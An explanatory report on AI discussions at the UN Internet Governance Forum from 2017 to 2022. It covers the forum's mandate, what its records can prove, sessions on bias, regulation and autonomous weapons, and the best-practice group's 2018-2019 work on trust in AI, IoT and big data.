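# Artificial Intelligence at the UN Internet Governance Forum, 2017 to 2022

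## What is the Internet Governance Forum, and what can its records show?

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly United Nations meeting at which governments, companies, technical bodies, academics and civil society groups discuss public policy for the internet. Its participants do not negotiate treaties or adopt binding rules. Artificial intelligence (AI) was among the subjects they discussed in Geneva (2017), Paris (2018), Berlin (2019), online (2020), Katowice (2021) and Addis Ababa (2022). Each meeting produced a large body of text, from live captions to a few pages of official conclusions. Different people wrote these records for different purposes, so what a reader can establish about AI at the forum depends on which records they use.

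### Origin and mandate

The forum came out of a UN summit on the information society, held in two phases, in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments there disagreed over who should oversee the internet's naming and addressing system, which the private body ICANN ran under a contract with the United States. A UN working group made four proposals, and governments accepted only the one for a discussion forum. The other three mostly concerned new oversight functions, and the United States was not prepared to give up its own role.

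The forum's lack of power is deliberate. The Tunis Agenda, the closing document of the World Summit on the Information Society, gave it "no oversight function" and described it as "a neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process". Governments also kept it out of the day-to-day running of the internet. They gave it twelve tasks, most of which amount to talking and informing, such as discussing public policy, passing on good practice, bringing together bodies whose work overlaps, and helping developing countries take part. AI fits most easily under the seventh task, which is to identify emerging issues, bring them to the attention of the relevant bodies and the public, and "where appropriate, make recommendations", though nobody has to follow them.

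Greece hosted the first meeting in Athens from 30 October to 2 November 2006. The mandate ran for five years and then for five more. On 16 December 2015, the UN General Assembly extended it for another ten years in its *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly*. That extension covers all six meetings from Geneva to Addis Ababa. In December 2025, the General Assembly adopted an outcome document with the same title that made the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The next meeting will take place in Nairobi and online from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to the Association for Progressive Communications (APC, 2026).

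### Who attends

The forum is multistakeholder, meaning that it is open to governments, business, civil society, academics and the technical community on an equal footing. Civil society was the largest group, with 42% of participants in 2018 and 45% in 2019, according to Digital Watch (2022), an observatory of the Geneva Internet Platform. The private sector made up about a fifth in both years and the technical community 11%. Governments' share fell from 21% to 16%, while that of intergovernmental organisations rose from 4% to 7%. So when a record of the forum mentions wide support for an idea, most of the supporters could not have committed a state to it.

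Attendance grew unevenly over the period. The IGF counted more than 2,000 people on site in Geneva. For Paris, it counted more than 3,000, about 1,000 of them online, and 62% of participants were newcomers (IGF, 2019). The Geneva figure excludes online participants and the later figures include them, so the growth from 2017 to 2018 is smaller than it looks. By the IGF's figures, 3,679 people from 161 countries took part in Berlin. Over 10,000 took part in Katowice, in person or online, which the IGF called a record. For Addis Ababa, the IGF (2022) gave a figure of 5,120 in a draft summary issued on the closing day.

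### How a topic enters the programme

The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) shapes the forum's programme, so no government or UN official decides alone that the forum will discuss AI. The UN Secretary-General appoints the MAG's members from the various stakeholder groups. In 2020 it had 49 members and, by the IGF's count, held 21 virtual meetings in addition to its two main ones. A small secretariat in Geneva handles the proposals and prepares the MAG's papers.

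The 2017 timetable gives a fair idea of how the forum was planned. The MAG first met at the start of March. Participants had until 3 May to propose workshops, and the MAG met again in mid-June, one of two in-person meetings at which it settled the programme. Governments and organisations had until 29 June to request an open forum, a session on their own work. Proposals for main sessions, the plenary sessions that MAG members organise for the whole meeting, were open until 15 August. The forum opened on 18 December. A workshop on a new subject therefore had to be proposed more than seven months ahead, and developments over the summer could reach the forum only through the later calls or through what speakers said in sessions already on the programme.

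According to the IGF's *Chair's Summary* for 2017, workshop proposers labelled their sessions with thematic tags, including ones they wrote in themselves, and the most popular tags determined the programme. Cybersecurity was the most popular, and AI was also a frequent tag. The tags show what people wanted to organise sessions about, but they are a poor measure of what the audience cared about or what governments meant to act on.

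For 2018 the MAG added an earlier step, a public call for issues. It built eight themes from the replies and cut the number of sessions so that fewer ran in parallel or overlapped. In 2019 the same kind of call yielded only three themes: data governance; digital inclusion; and security, safety, stability and resilience. Session organisers had to place their proposal under one of the three and could then add narrower tags, so anyone proposing an AI session for the Berlin meeting that year had to fit it under data, inclusion or security. According to the IGF's booklet on digital inclusion, MAG members drafted sample policy questions to help proposers, and small groups of MAG volunteers coordinated the sessions under each theme. By 2022 the programme had five themes, one with AI in its title.

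The IGF's summaries for 2017, 2018 and 2020 give the number of sessions of each main type.

| Session type | Who runs it | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main session | MAG members, for the whole meeting | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Workshop | Participants whose proposal the MAG selected | 99 | 71 | 84 |
| Open forum | A government or organisation, on its own work | 45 | 27 | 27 |
| Dynamic coalition session | A standing group of volunteers on one subject | 15 | 15 | 18 |
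| Best Practice Forum session | A one-year working group | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| National and regional session | Organisers of local versions of the IGF | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The Geneva and Paris meetings also had 24 lightning sessions each. In Geneva, these were 20-minute talks in the exhibition area. Many groups held events before the official opening.

What a session's record can show depends on the type of session. In an open forum, an institution presents its own work, usually in a favourable light. In a workshop, the proposer chooses the speakers, though the MAG looks for a mix of backgrounds. Only a main session addresses the whole meeting. A rise in the number of AI sessions from one year to the next may only reflect a longer programme. The programme shrank to 171 sessions in 2018 and grew to more than 300 by 2021, and the 275 sessions of 2020 include 80 pre-events.

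### Best Practice Forums

The IGF calls the work done between its yearly meetings "intersessional". In these years, this work was done mainly through Best Practice Forums (BPFs), open groups that each collect experience on one issue and publish a report. The MAG chooses the subjects and approves each group for one year, so a group that wants to continue must ask again. In 2017 the MAG approved three BPFs, on cybersecurity, gender and access, and local content.

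A few volunteers offer to coordinate the group, and anyone interested can join its mailing list and online calls. The group appeals for contributions and discusses its draft at a session of the annual meeting before issuing a final document. The minutes in the IGF's *BPF Internet of Things* (2019) record the start of one such year for the group that dealt with AI. The MAG had approved its proposal, and four people had volunteered as co-coordinators. Twelve people appear on the list for the first call in March 2019, including the coordinators and a member of the secretariat. Participants suggested ways to involve others, such as research networks and the previous year's contributors.

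Anyone can contribute to a BPF, but this openness does not make the group representative. A BPF report is good evidence of what its contributors thought worth recommending, and it usually covers its subject in more depth than a 90-minute panel can. But the full meeting does not vote on the report, and the practices people submit are called "best practices" without any test of whether they work. The IGF later added policy networks, such as the 2023 Policy Network on AI, to study whole policy fields.

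### How the Messages are written

Since 2017, each meeting has also produced IGF Messages, short points that summarize the discussions for policymakers who did not attend. Critics have long wanted the forum to produce more than talk, and President Emmanuel Macron asked it in Paris for "tangible policy proposals". The Messages are the nearest thing the IGF has to a collective conclusion, but nobody negotiates them line by line, and the process for writing them has changed several times.

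In 2017 the Swiss hosts wrote the Geneva Messages with the secretariat, the MAG chair and the organisers of the main sessions. The Messages drew only on the main and high-level sessions, so they did not directly include what participants said in 99 workshops and 45 open forums.

The secretariat took over preparing the IGF Messages in 2018. According to the IGF's publications page, the secretariat and the session organisers derived the Messages from the session reports, theme by theme. Workshops now contributed too, but readers could no longer tell which session a given point came from.

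The *Paris Messages for the IGF 2018* (2018) are easily confused with the UN's own Messages from the Paris meeting. More than a hundred volunteer students wrote them with French civil society and technical bodies, including AFNIC, which manages the .fr domain, and the French chapter of the Internet Society. They use the same eight themes as the UN's Messages and were meant to cover the same main sessions and workshops. They are described in the text as "non-binding principles" and open with a declaration-style preamble that calls the internet "a common good for every citizen". A quotation from this document is evidence of what a group of French volunteers concluded from the meeting, not a statement by the IGF.

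At the 2019 meeting in Berlin, the IGF posted the Messages on its website as drafts, in three documents, one per theme, for participants to comment on. It did this on the mornings of the third and fourth days. The IGF based the drafts on the organisers' reports and on live discussions, and kept updating them after the meeting as the session reports came in. In 2020 the secretariat wrote the Messages under four themes and, according to the IGF, used transcripts as well as reports and live discussion. Of the six years, 2020 is the only one for which the IGF lists transcripts among its sources.

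At Katowice, session organisers took over the first selection of material by naming key takeaways and calls for action at the end of each session. The secretariat compiled these into a draft, published it for review and marked the text as final on 6 January 2022 (IGF, 2021). The procedure for Addis Ababa was similar. According to the IGF, the Messages again drew on individual session reports. The head of the secretariat announced the draft on 27 December 2022, with comments due by 6 January 2023. In an email, the secretariat also described the final version as an input to consultations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation then in preparation. Ten days over the new year was a short time for a worldwide public to correct a digest of some 300 sessions, especially one that the IGF calls the "primary outcome" of the meeting.

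### What each record can prove

The live captions are the first source to consult for who said what, though they don't show whether anyone agreed. Stenographers produce them during the session, and the IGF posts them as transcripts, with a warning that they may contain errors. In the IGF (2021) transcript of the Katowice closing ceremony, for example, the host announces "the song dance and assemble", presumably a song and dance ensemble. Errors like this affect names, numbers and technical terms most, and a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The IGF also puts video recordings of its sessions online, so a reader can check any phrase that matters.

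Organisers also write reports on their own sessions. These identify the session and usually its main points, and for 2021 the IGF published them with separate fields for takeaways and calls to action. The organisers chose the subject and the speakers, and many organisers work for bodies with a position to promote, so a call to action is best attributed to the organiser who wrote it. The IGF's website describes the 2017 reports as unedited. For the 2021 meeting in Katowice, the IGF planned to have organisers scan Twitter for comments and take them into account, so a point in one of those reports may not have come from anyone on the panel.

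The Geneva Internet Platform and DiploFoundation, a training and research organisation, send their own rapporteurs. Their reports come out quickly and, because the rapporteurs did not organise the sessions, are a useful check on the organiser's version of a disputed point. The reports paraphrase, so they cannot replace the captions for exact words. The platform is not wholly independent of the forum's community, as the Internet Society supported its final report for 2020, which Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF) 2020* acknowledges. Digital Watch's *Internet Governance Forum 2022* drew on reports from over 100 sessions, about a third of the programme, and on a computer analysis of 188 transcripts, which will have carried over any errors in the captions. Because coverage is incomplete, a remark's absence from these reports is very weak evidence that nobody made it. Some pages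 also offer a machine-made text alongside the human one. In *IGF 2021*, for example, a link below Edwards's report on the Katowice opening ceremony leads to an automated summary from a DiploFoundation experiment.

Chair's summaries are a less direct record of the discussion. They are reliable for dates, hosts, formal speeches and session counts, but they condense the substance of dozens of sessions into a paragraph and use words like "consensus" without identifying who agreed. The 2018 summary, for instance, reports "a consensus on the importance and relevance of cybersecurity", although no one had voted on it. A notice in the same volume states that the views in it are those of its individual authors and do not imply any opinion on the part of the United Nations.

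The Messages are the weakest evidence of what people said, since they name no speakers and have passed through at least one round of selection. They are, however, the best source for what the IGF published as its own summary of a meeting, and a remark in the captions cannot replace them for that purpose. The IGF makes a similar distinction on its web page for 2020, *15th annual meeting Internet Governance Forum*. It lists the Messages under "IGF outputs" and the reports of the Best Practice Forums under "intersessional outputs". Policy recommendations and voluntary commitments are listed under "participant outputs" and belong to the participants who made them.

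## What did participants say about AI in Geneva, Paris and Berlin, 2017 to 2019?

AI had no main session of its own at the Geneva meeting in December 2017, so participants discussed it mostly in workshops and open forums. But the sub-theme that covered AI, big data, the Internet of Things and virtual reality had more dedicated sessions than any other.

At least seven of the 99 workshops and two of the 45 open forums had AI in their titles, about 6% of these sessions. The number may be slightly higher, because the IGF's published list leaves out four workshops and three open forums. Two lightning talks and one pre-event dealt with algorithms. Counting titles also misses sessions where AI came up under another heading, such as an open forum on big data, business and human rights.

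Topics at the nine sessions included disinformation, public services and AI in Asia. Yi Ma, an engineering professor at Berkeley, opened a workshop on ethics, according to the Geneva Internet Platform's *Social responsibility and ethics in artificial intelligence* (2017). *Artificial Intelligence and inclusion* (2017), also from the Platform, describes a workshop that presented the results of a three-day event held in Rio de Janeiro the month before. By the IGF's account, the sessions were mainly about policy, regulation and the needs of developing countries. Few of them explained how the technology works.

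### "AI: Intelligent machines, smart policies"

Japan's communications ministry and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, ran this workshop on 20 December. They had used the same title for a conference in Paris two months earlier. Wonki Min, a former deputy science minister of South Korea, moderated. The six speakers and the audience had 90 minutes, and most of the speakers presented work already under way elsewhere.

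Masahiko Tominaga, a Japanese vice-minister, talked about "AI networking", his ministry's term for AI systems that connect to each other over the internet. He expected large benefits, but also risks, including a lack of transparency and "loss of control". Since such services cross borders, he wanted countries to discuss them together. Japan had proposed at a 2016 G7 meeting that G7 members take the lead on guidelines for AI developers, and an expert group at his ministry had since drafted nine principles. Tominaga stressed that the principles were non-binding and that the group did not intend to regulate AI.

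The captions, the Internet Governance Forum's *AI* (2017), begin the list of principles with "declaration" and omit one of the nine. Tominaga then explained the first principle as paying attention to how AI systems connect, so he almost certainly said "collaboration". The Geneva Internet Platform's *AI* (2017) also has "declaration" and the same eight items, which suggests that its rapporteur worked partly from the captions. It therefore does not independently confirm them on this point.

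They also differ on who spoke for the OECD. The captions give Carolyn Nguyen, who was the speaker from Microsoft, and the Geneva Internet Platform gives Anne Carblanc, a head of division at the OECD. Saez (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence Holds Enticing Promise, Needs Framework, Say OECD, Microsoft, IEEE*, names the economist Karine Perset. Saez is probably right, because she reported on the session for the news service Intellectual Property Watch and photographed the panel, and a captioner could easily mishear "Karine" as "Carolyn".

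Perset said that the OECD was taking stock of AI initiatives and would begin its analysis in early 2018. She said it might then write high-level, non-binding principles for governments, and it did so in 2019. She also passed on worries from the Paris conference about jobs, privacy and the centralisation of power. Some participants there thought AI could hit employment in trucking within five years. An OECD study had found that only 11% of adults read better than AI.

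Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, was the only speaker to argue at length about what AI can and cannot become. She defined intelligence as "doing the right thing at the right time" and called general intelligence "a complete myth". She argued that finding the right action means searching through possible plans, and that the number of plans multiplies with each further step. She said there are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe, so no machine could store them all. She concluded that no algorithm will ever know everything, because computation takes time, space and energy.

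This is a sound argument against a perfect or all-knowing machine, but it doesn't rule out one that is better than people at most things. Chess programs beat the best human players without searching every possible game. Bryson explained that exhaustive search is unnecessary because humans build on what earlier humans found out, and machine learning uses the same results.

It also picks up human prejudice that way. Bryson described research on word embeddings, which represent words as numbers based on how people use them in text. The associations between jobs and gender in web text had a correlation of about 90% with American employment statistics. More data would not remove such a bias, because the data accurately describe an unequal world. Somebody has to decide what a fair result would be, and Bryson regarded that as a job for politics. She also opposed a proposal in the European Parliament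 to make AI a legal person. Legal personhood works for companies, to the extent that it does, because a court can punish the humans behind them.

Speakers differed on how much law AI needed. Karen McCabe of the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, said that "effective public policies and government regulations will be needed". Without them, she expected critical failures and loss of life, which could stifle whole industries. The IEEE had 13 working groups on the ethics of AI and was preparing 11 standards. Nguyen objected to the idea that AI was unregulated, saying that rules on privacy, credit reporting and vehicle safety already applied to it. She preferred to talk about trust instead of ethics because ethics differ from one society to another.

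McCabe and Nguyen could both have been right, since a law may apply to AI and still leave gaps. Perset said part of the OECD's work was to find out where existing frameworks were enough and where new safeguards might be needed. Nobody on the panel named a specific gap in civilian law that a new rule should close.

The audience was more interested in power and money. A participant from Brazil complained that technology companies enforced their intellectual property rights when poorer countries needed access to the technology. Nguyen had asked governments to fund research, and a participant from Cambridge asked whether Microsoft paid all the tax it could. Nguyen replied that the company complied with the rules in every country where it operated. A third participant, responding to Bryson's definition of intelligence, asked who gets to define what is right. Bryson answered most of these questions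 by saying that the real problem was inequality and that governments existed to deal with it.

### "Making artificial intelligence work for equity and social justice"

Civil society groups had raised similar questions at a workshop in the same room earlier that afternoon. The Just Net Coalition, a network that campaigns for a fairer internet, organised the workshop with partners including the Association for Progressive Communications. Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, an Indian organisation, moderated. He asked the panel to treat AI as a social force that was reorganising the economy, government and personal relationships, regardless of the current technology.

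J. Carlos Lara of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, said his region was merely a customer for AI, buying finished systems with little influence on their design or data. He thought social problems could have only social solutions. Mishi Choudhary of the Software Freedom Law Centre in India called for transparency about software and data, and for training data that reflected more kinds of people. She warned that governments, including her own, now put innovation ahead of other values and that "the price may be democracy". Intellectual Property Watch (2017) opened its report on the session with what is probably this remark, credited only to "a speaker".

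Participants disagreed most sharply over whether anyone can program a machine to be fair. Norbert Bollow of the Just Net Coalition said that a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, needs a great deal of data and a precise definition of what it should maximise. A social media company can set advertising profit as the goal, but Bollow said that nobody could do the same with social good, "because you can't put that into a number", according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Making Artificial Intelligence Work for Equity and Social Justice* (2017).

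A member of the audience replied that there are indicators of social justice, such as the gap between rich and poor. A program can work towards a smaller gap, but this only partly answers Bollow, because whoever picks that indicator has already decided what justice means. Malavika Jayaram of the Digital Asia Hub, a research centre in Hong Kong, said a class at Princeton had tried to define fairness and come up with 21 definitions, which suggests how hard that decision is. Bollow later concluded from this difficulty that the goals of important AI systems were becoming a public affair, in which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens the right to take part.

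Jayaram was also wary of treating AI only as a source of discrimination. Some of her students in Hong Kong had told her that shops, banks and nightclubs already treated them badly because of how they looked. They hoped for fairer treatment online, where nobody could see them.

Singh made three proposals. Regulators could set social targets for AI in critical areas such as health and transport. Developers could make their systems record the reasons for each decision in human language, so that someone could audit them. Governments could keep AI from becoming too centralised, even if some efficiency was lost. He argued that one company holding all the transport data might run the system better than three companies would, but it would also have all the power. A participant added that when control of land became concentrated in the past, people demanded accountability and redistribution.

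Preetam Maloor of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, was more optimistic. He thought AI could help with health, nutrition and disability if the UN coordinated its work, studied the effects on jobs and helped poorer countries take part. He also objected to calling all AI a black box, because people can inspect how some kinds of trained system work. In the captions, his opening speech appears under Hans Klein's name. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Making artificial intelligence work for equity and social justice* (2017) attributes it to Maloor, and other panellists refer to "Preetam" later in the captions, so the platform's attribution is more reliable.

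### UNESCO's open forum

UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, held a one-hour session on big data and AI on the last morning. About 80 people attended. Xianhong Hu of UNESCO chaired it and asked that human rights, openness, access for all and participation by many groups guide the new technologies. UNESCO was already promoting these four principles for the internet.

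Mila Romanoff of UN Global Pulse, the Secretary-General's initiative on big data and AI, gave the most practical examples in the three sessions. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, her colleagues analysed public tweets to find out what people needed and where. Anonymised mobile phone data could show how people moved during a flood. Her team weighed the likely benefits of each project against the likely harms, including harm to groups, before starting it. "Many times, we actually had to say no", she said, even to projects that used only public data.

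Sophie Kwasny of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, described planned changes to its 1981 data protection convention, which countries outside Europe can also join. People would gain a right not to be subject to a significant decision that a machine makes alone, without anyone considering their views. They could also ask for the reasoning behind a decision and object to the processing of their data. These rights would apply only to personal data, and Kwasny pointed out that anonymised data may stop being anonymous when combined with other data. This was the most concrete legal proposal in any of the three sessions, and the Council of Europe was able to put it before governments.

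Nanjira Sambuli of the Web Foundation, which campaigns for digital equality, doubted that technology or good principles would be enough to protect human rights. "No technology will make up for the lack of political or social will" to do so, she said. She added that in states that do not respect rights, AI would become another weapon for those already in power. She suggested looking at who had benefited from earlier technologies before bringing AI to poorer communities.

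Hu also wrote the organiser's report on the session, UNESCO's *IGF 2017* (2017). It includes Sambuli's warning and the right concerning automated decisions that Kwasny mentioned. It also includes Romanoff's point about the value of big data in a crisis and her general remark about privacy risks, but omits the projects her team had turned down. The captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Exploring Implications of Big and Artificial Intelligence for Knowledge Societies and SDGs* (2017) do include those projects.

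### Autonomous weapons and loss of control

Participants discussed weapons and the control of AI, though none of the nine session titles mentions either subject. At the smart policies workshop, someone from Geneva (the captions give no name) asked what safeguards there were against AI that "runs away from us, either on purpose or on its own". Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy answered with the example of autonomous weapons. States had discussed them at the UN for several years without agreeing on limits. Some people wanted to ban them in advance, as states had banned blinding lasers in the 1990s. Rickli hoped civil society would put pressure on governments, because he feared it would be too late once the weapons existed, since computer code is hard to recall after its release.

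His answer dealt with people misusing AI more than with AI acting on its own. Bryson addressed the second issue, but she did not think AI was a special case. She said humanity had been increasing its intelligence and numbers since the invention of writing, and had already become "a runaway process" that had wiped out most other large animals. She saw AI as part of that process, and regulation and political vigilance as the remedy. Her answer leaves open what to do if the people in charge of a system can no longer correct it, and Tominaga, who had raised loss of control at the start, had already left to catch a plane.

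At the equity workshop, Maloor mentioned a group of UN experts under the Indian ambassador, apparently the one on autonomous weapons, and called it "a whole separate process". The forum may have spent so little time on autonomous weapons partly because diplomats were already discussing them elsewhere in Geneva.

In the three sessions described here, jobs, bias and inequality between countries got far more time than autonomous weapons and the future of humanity, which took up a few minutes at most. The Geneva Internet Platform's *Final Report from the 12th Internet Governance Forum* (2018), however, says that AI "dominated the discussion on the digital future", with topics from autonomous weapons to the future of humanity. The report also describes a new digital divide, in which the United States and China were making national plans for AI while other countries still struggled to get people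 online.

### What the Geneva Messages kept

The Geneva Messages, part of the Internet Governance Forum's (2017) summary of the meeting, mention AI or machine learning in only three places. All three come from main sessions on other subjects, since the Messages did not draw on workshops.

- **Work:** Some speakers at the session on digital transformation saw AI as a new route to development. Others pointed to "bias and imbalances in algorithmic decision making" and to disruption of the labour market.
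- **Rights:** Participants expected AI and the Internet of Things to have both good and bad effects on human rights. They suggested standards and principles on security, privacy, ethics and accountability.
- **Gender:** Several speakers wanted joint action so that opaque algorithms and machine learning systems would not make gender-biased decisions.

The Messages cover AI's benefits and risks in general terms but include very little about what anyone proposed to do. They don't mention autonomous weapons, loss of control, Singh's proposals on audits and centralisation, or the Council of Europe's right concerning automated decisions.

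### Paris, 2018

At the Paris meeting in November 2018, 15 of the 171 sessions, or about 9%, were in the emerging technologies category. This category is broader than AI, so the figure is not comparable with the count of AI titles for Geneva.

This time the forum gave the subject a main session, on 12 November. Speakers continued the argument that McCabe and Nguyen had begun in Geneva. Some thought consumer protection law was enough to deal with AI, and others thought AI needed its own ethics. Whether consumer law is enough depends largely on who is harmed, because it mainly protects people who buy or use a product, and a person whom a bank or an employer assesses with AI may do neither.

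According to the session report, "feedback from the audience proposed a global approach" based on human rights, but the same point appears in the IGF Messages for that year as "agreement in the room". A proposal from the floor shows only that at least one participant liked the idea. Agreement would require some sign from everyone else, such as a show of hands, because silence doesn't show agreement. It is therefore safest to cite the point as a proposal from the audience unless the captions support calling it an agreement.

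On the same day, President Macron and UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed the meeting. Macron wanted an international group of experts on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. He also asked the forum to produce "tangible policy proposals". Guterres also thought discussion alone was not enough, and he asked the forum to bring in philosophers, anthropologists and other scholars alongside its usual participants.

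On 14 November, UNESCO returned to AI with a session on human rights and sustainable development. Guy Berger, UNESCO's director for freedom of expression, opened the session. One of his colleagues worried that if the world waited too long, "directions would have been set" and it would be very difficult to go back and put things right (Internet Governance Forum, *Artificial Intelligence for Human Rights and SDGs*, 2018). Rickli had made much the same point about weapons a year earlier. The UNESCO speaker applied it to AI as a whole and asked how governments were responding.

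### Berlin, 2019

Berlin had no separate theme for AI, and organisers could pair the subject with data, as UNESCO had done in Geneva. An open forum on the second day covered policy options for both big data and AI. The host asked people to come to the front and make it "like a roundtable conversation", according to the captions in the Internet Governance Forum's *Formulating Policy Options for Big Data and AI Development* (2019). At the smart policies workshop in Geneva, the audience had to ask its questions in batches because there were six prepared talks.

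## What did the best-practice group on AI produce?

From 2018 to 2020, one of the Best Practice Forums worked on AI between the annual meetings and published a report on each year's work.

### Why the group joined AI to connected devices and data

MAG members apparently first planned a group on AI alone. In an undated draft proposal on the IGF website, they wrote that many users and decision makers were not fully informed about AI's benefits and disadvantages. In another proposal, the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practise Forum on Artificial Intelligence, IoT and Big Data*, they added big data and the Internet of Things (IoT), meaning objects and sensors connected to the internet. They reasoned that AI applications on the internet mostly work together with these two.

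The group's first report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2018), uses a smart city to explain how the three technologies are linked. Sensors collect large amounts of data, which AI uses to predict public transport or rubbish collection needs. The group drew the technologies as three overlapping circles and limited itself to the area where all three meet, though it admitted that the edges were "blurry, at best". This made the subject manageable, but AI that needs no connected devices got less attention.

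Concettina Cassa, a MAG member from Italy's digital agency, and Sumon Ahmed Sabir coordinated the first year's work, with support from Wim Degezelle, a consultant to the IGF secretariat. The group held its first call on 15 June 2018 and ran a short survey to find topics. It published a draft on 1 November, discussed it in Paris on 14 November and issued the final report in December.

None of the three reports gives a total number of contributors. The IGF lists 16 participants for one call in 2018 and nine for the call on 7 August, so about a dozen people probably did most of the work, although at least 60 attended the Paris session.

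### The eight practices of 2018

A reader can act on practices 1 and 2 and on parts of 5 and 6. The other four are goals without a method.

1. Define terms narrowly. People should specify which technology and which use they mean. Otherwise, a rule meant for one application may have unintended effects on others, and science fiction may distract from the discussion.
2. Be neutral about technology. Lawmakers should look at what an application does and not at how it works, because the technology changes quickly.
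3. Collaborate. Officials, engineers, academics and civil society should work together to protect privacy, security and networks while encouraging innovation. The group did not suggest what to do when these aims conflict.
4. Consider ethics and human rights. Developers should do so from the outset and keep doing so once a system is in use. The group left open how anyone would check.
5. Watch out for bias and incomplete data. Data may leave people out because they are offline, because a country restricts the export of data, or because a company only studies certain markets. Statisticians can sometimes compensate by weighting the data, and users should always acknowledge the limits.
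6. Make privacy and transparency a policy goal and a business practice. Companies can publish transparency reports, but the group offered no comparable step for privacy.
7. Secure systems before they reach the market. The group wanted to distinguish irresponsible flaws from those that nobody could have foreseen, but did not explain how.
8. Support small and medium-sized companies. The group expected cheaper computing services to help them compete with firms that hold far more data.

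The weighting described in practice 5 works only if the data include some people from the underrepresented group. It also doesn't help with the problem Joanna Bryson described in Geneva, where the data are accurate but describe an unequal society.

Practices 7 and 8 contain political positions. Contributors wrote that if companies were responsible for security failures, the cost would become part of the price of their products, but they concluded that self-regulation "may be the best way forward". They also thought the best answer to large firms' control of data was competition, not the regulation of monopolies. They did not say how a competitive market would develop if a few firms already had most of the data.

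The group did not follow practice 2 consistently. Elsewhere in the report, contributors pointed out that even the developers of a deep learning system may not know why it reached a decision. They wanted to restrict the use of such systems for decisions that greatly affect someone's life. This restriction depends on how the technology works, whereas a neutral rule would require an explanation for any such decision, whatever method produced it.

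Speakers at the Paris session also disagreed about regulation, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence, big data and internet of things* (2018). Taylor Bentley of the Canadian government preferred a general framework to specific laws. Peter Micek of Access Now, a digital rights group, welcomed a new Californian law that required manufacturers of connected devices to take reasonable security measures. The law applies to one type of technology, an approach that practice 2 advises against.

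Michael Nelson of the internet company Cloudflare spoke on the panel and wrote the group's record of the session. By his count, more than ten speakers wanted applications that people could trust, and several wanted more specific examples. The group took up both requests the following year.

### "Justified trust"

In 2019 Cassa coordinated the work with Nelson and the researcher Alex Comninos, and the group scheduled 13 calls between March and November. The group published its final report, the Internet Governance Forum's *Best Practice Forum on Internet of Things, Big Data, Artificial Intelligence* (2020), in January 2020. The report covers three policy challenges: trust in the technologies, their uptake, and the collection and use of data.

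The group wanted people to have "correct (and justified) trust". People who trust a technology too little miss its benefits, and those who trust it too much expose themselves to risks they do not know about. The group listed seven things people may or may not trust in a system: its security, reliability, availability, transparency, ethics, compliance with rules, and the legal responsibility of its provider. Improving one can make another worse. A security measure may intrude on privacy, for example, so policymakers have to choose a balance.

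The group also discussed whether trust has levels, like Maslow's pyramid of human needs. Availability would be at the bottom, followed by reliability and accountability, with privacy and human rights at the top. The best possible trust at each level would depend on the levels below it. But a surveillance system can be available, reliable and secure and still violate human rights, so trust at the lower levels is not enough reason to use a system.

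The definition is sensible but hard to apply. To judge whether people trust a system too much, someone has to know how well it works, and the group did not propose a way to measure how well a system works. It referred readers who wanted more detail to academic research.

### The survey

The group launched a public survey on its definition in July 2019. By 24 September, two weeks before the deadline, it had ten replies, according to slides in the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF2019 BPF IoT, Big Data, AI* (2019). The forum's *IGF2019 BPF IoT, Big Data, AI Compilation of survey feedback* (2019) shows 14 marks for respondents' regions: five for Asia-Pacific, five for Europe, three for Latin America and the Caribbean, one for Africa, and none for North America or the Middle East.

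At least two respondents were already involved in the group's work. June Parris had joined its calls, and Christine Tan later spoke at its Berlin session. The replies are useful as a collection of ideas, but not as evidence of what internet users in general think. The group considered a second survey asking people to rank the policy challenges, but the final report contains no ranking.

Several respondents agreed with the definition. One wanted absolute certainty on some principles, such as that AI must never make a life-or-death decision without human involvement. Another preferred "informed and controlled" trust, in which a company tells users where their data go, notifies them of changes and lets them opt out. This kind of trust is easier to check than justified trust because an auditor can see whether a company sent the notice.

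The group's summary did not represent every reply accurately. One respondent called the definition "not ethical" and preferred the phrase "it works in most cases", since nobody can test every scenario. The final report recorded this as a complaint that the definition "lacks an ethical component" and omitted the point about testing.

### A flood alarm in China

The final report includes a flood alarm in the Chinese village of Li Xing Cun as an example of AI applied to a social problem. FIOT Open Lab, a non-profit body with government backing, built it. Four monitoring systems measure the water level and speed, rainfall, wind and humidity, and take pictures of the river and the ground. They send the data to an online platform, where a deep learning program analyses it. If the program detects a coming flood, it sets off an alarm early enough for residents to leave.

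FIOT had submitted the example in its reply to the survey. It also warned that the system "is not accurate in the very beginning" and needs a period of training, and that someone has to explain this to the villagers. It mentioned the initial cost of training the program to analyse images. The group left both the warning and the cost out of the final report, which also has no figures on missed floods, false alarms or evacuations.

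The warning about accuracy would have illustrated justified trust well. Villagers who trust the alarm too much in its first months may stay at home because it hasn't sounded. After several false alarms, they may trust it too little and ignore a real one.

At the group's Berlin session on 28 November, speakers gave similar examples, though not all clearly involved AI. One was a phone-based communication system that Liberia's health ministry launched during the Ebola outbreak, according to Digital Watch's *Best practice forum on IoT, big data, and AI* (2019). Salomão David of Mozambique's communications regulator described floating sensors that help his country prepare for cyclones. He said analysing so much data takes time that rescuers need for finding people, and that it is difficult to consider ethics during a disaster.

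### Uptake and data

On uptake, the group recommended support for research, training and digital literacy, especially for uses that are not very profitable. It also listed five concerns:

- Algorithms that learn from old data may repeat past patterns.
- They may reflect the biases of their developers.
- The benefits may go mainly to people who already have power.
- The risks may fall on people who cannot opt out or go to court.
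- Developers may neglect ethics and fundamental rights.

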